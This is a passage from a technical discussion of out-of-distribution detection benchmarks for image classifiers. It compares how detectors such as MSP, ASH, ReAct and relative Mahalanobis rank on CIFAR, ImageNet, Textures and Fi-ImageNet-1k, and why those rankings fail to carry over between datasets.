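OpenOOD v1.5 also has benchmarks for ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, which share the same outlier sets. The near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21k categories. The ImageNet-200 classifiers are ResNet-18s, as for CIFAR, and the ImageNet-1K classifier is a ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report.

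| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
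| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |

ASH and ReAct are the top two detectors on both ImageNet-1K groups, although neither beats MSP on CIFAR-10. On the near sets, the nearest-neighbour detector is 2.6 points above MSP on CIFAR-10 but 4.9 below it on ImageNet-1K. On the far sets, it beats MSP by two to five points in all three benchmarks. Its CIFAR-10 result is therefore a fair guide to how it compares with MSP on far outliers, but not on near ones.

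Across the 19 detectors with results on both, the rank correlation between the near scores for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K is 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few detectors, a value this low could easily be due to chance. Some detectors do rank similarly on both. The relative Mahalanobis detector is second on CIFAR-10 and fourth on ImageNet-1K, and the version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers is near the bottom on both.

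ASH gains about 12 points relative to MSP on the near sets when the data change from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-200. The network is a ResNet-18 in both cases, so a larger network can't be the main reason that the detectors' relative performance changes. The data differ in many ways, such as image size, number of classes and choice of outliers, and these results do not separate their effects.

Gains from special training methods also do not always carry over to larger datasets. LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training, beats ordinary training with MSP by 4.3 points on the near sets for CIFAR-10 but scores 1.4 points lower on those for ImageNet-1K. On the far sets, it leads by about six points for both datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training on large datasets.

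The ImageNet ranking also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues find that ASH and ReAct do much worse on each of two transformers than on the ResNet-50, whereas the relative Mahalanobis detector does better. They suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks.

Pretrained models such as CLIP lead by a wide margin on CIFAR's far sets, including house numbers and textures, but not on ImageNet. InterNeg, which uses a pretrained model, has AUROCs of 82.20% on ImageNet's near sets and 96.71% on its far sets. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training picture, reaches 82.16% and 96.05% with ASH.

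### Textures as an outlier set for ImageNet

OpenOOD uses Textures as a far set for both CIFAR and ImageNet, but Textures is less suitable for ImageNet. Yang and colleagues searched Textures for CIFAR classes and found nothing to remove. ImageNet's thousand classes, however, include honeycombs and spider webs, which overlap with the Textures categories "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed".

*In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, checked for such overlaps by taking 400 pictures from each of eleven outlier sets and removing those that contained an ImageNet object. The check removed 28% of the Textures pictures, leaving 288. The two overlapping categories make up only about 4% of Textures, so most of the removed pictures must have come from other categories. They may include, for example, zebras filed under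 "striped". *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reuses the cleaned samples.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the full and cleaned sets with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to length 1 before applying the Mahalanobis distance, was the best of 21 detectors on Textures. It accepted 21.2% of the full set as ID but 9.7% of the cleaned sample, and its AUROC rose from 94.1% to 98.3%.

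If the sample is representative, these figures also imply that the detector accepted about half of the removed pictures, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images. A detector that responded only to class could not have exceeded an AUROC of 86% on the full set. Mahalanobis++ reached 94.1%, which suggests that it flagged many ImageNet objects because the photographs show them as close-up surfaces. The benchmark counts each of these rejections as a success, although the classifier may have had a correct label for the picture.

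The contamination also affects comparisons between networks, because the pictures of known classes leave better networks less room to improve on Textures. With the best detector for each set, Textures is the second easiest of the eleven full sets for a ResNet-50 but only the sixth easiest for EVA02-L. Switching from the ResNet-50 to EVA02-L reduces the share of accepted outliers from 33.7% to 21.2% on Textures, but from 44.9% to 5.8% on OpenImage-O.

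ViM's large advantage on Textures does not clearly carry over to ImageNet. It beats the energy score on that dataset by more than five points with either CIFAR set as the in-distribution data, but by only 0.4 points in the ImageNet comparison that Xu and colleagues report, which uses a different kind of network.

### One architecture trained 56 ways

A CIFAR ranking usually comes from one training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues trained 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in recipe, including image alterations, training schedules and pretraining without labels. The interaction between classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, and for 33% when they left out the near sets, where all detectors struggle.

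ReAct, ASH and SCALE, a close relative of ASH, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original 2016 recipe. Krumpl and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors are over-specialised to that network, because researchers usually develop detectors on it. More elaborate recipes change the pattern of strong activations that these detectors rely on. SCALE still had the best mean rank across the 56 networks, at 5.15, but its results varied widely.

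The Gram detector was more stable and had the second-best mean rank, at 6.54, despite poor OpenOOD results on CIFAR-10, where it averages 58.7% on the near sets and 71.7% on the far sets. However, the eight outlier sets behind that rank include MNIST, FashionMNIST and synthetic images, which probably suit a detector that uses early layers. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, which has none of these, Gram scores well below MSP.

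More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution images. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level the original recipe reached, average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

Classification errors can still change the order of two detectors. Averaged over the networks and outlier categories, MSP had an AUROC of 90.7% when the ID images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified, while the nearest-neighbour detector had 89.1% and 84.0%. If these four AUROCs stayed the same, MSP would lead by 0.7 points at the CIFAR-10 classifiers' error rate of 5%, and the nearest-neighbour detector would lead by 2.5 points at the CIFAR-100 classifiers' 23%. But in the actual near scores, the nearest-neighbour detector is ahead on CIFAR-10 and about level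 with MSP on CIFAR-100. Error rates alone therefore don't explain why the ranking changes between datasets.

The study includes no CIFAR networks, so it is only indirect evidence about CIFAR rankings. Still, if a new training recipe can reorder detectors when the data and architecture stay the same, a ranking from one recipe on CIFAR is weak evidence of how detectors will rank on a network with a different recipe, data and architecture.

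### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Most ImageNet benchmarks take their outliers from other collections, so detectors can recognise them by image source. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for mislabelled outliers in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 did show an ImageNet class and 980 were too unclear to judge. The other 655, from 522 classes, became Fi-ImageNet-1k. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

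Every tested combination of network and detector accepted at least 51% of these outliers, again with ID images as the positives. The best network trained or adapted on ImageNet labels, a version of DINOv3, accepted 64.4%. With the best detector for each dataset, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k but only 16.9% of NINCO. With 655 images, the standard error of such a percentage is at most two points, so the small sample can't explain the difference.

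The images are difficult partly because of how they were selected. ImageNet's original labellers had mislabelled all 655, and more than half show something closely related to the class they were mislabelled as. The 51% shows that high scores on the usual sets do not extend to outliers this close to the training classes. Because of the selection, it does not estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

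NegLabel accepts a much larger share of outliers on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on CIFAR-10. With CLIP ViT-B/16, it accepts 6.6% of the far outliers and 28.8% of the near outliers for CIFAR-10, according to Xu and colleagues. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, a version with a shorter word list accepts 80.2% of the outliers.

The benchmark also tests whether the detectors that lead on CIFAR-10 do well on hard near outliers. The table gives the share of Fi-ImageNet-1k images that detectors accept when used with three of the eight supervised networks.

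| Detector | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 87.2% | 94.2% |

The nearest-neighbour detector ranked first on CIFAR-10's near sets but does worse than MSP on seven of the eight networks, while the relative Mahalanobis detector ranked second and does better than MSP on seven. A good CIFAR-10 result can therefore carry over, but a reader could not have told from the CIFAR-10 scores alone which of the two would. Choosing from the standard ImageNet ranking would not have been safer, because ASH, the leader on ImageNet-1K, does worse than MSP in all three columns.

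An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues also bears on the dispute about pretraining. They tested eight CLIP-type models with NegLabel and different word lists. The best combination still accepted 51.2% of outliers, using a list of WordNet entries and close relatives of each ImageNet class suggested by a language model. When they supplied the true names of the 522 outlier classes, the same model accepted only 6.0%. It could evidently recognise most of these classes, and had failed mainly because their names were not on the list. No real detector could have that list in advance, but the result shows that a class can be familiar to a pretrained model and still go undetected.
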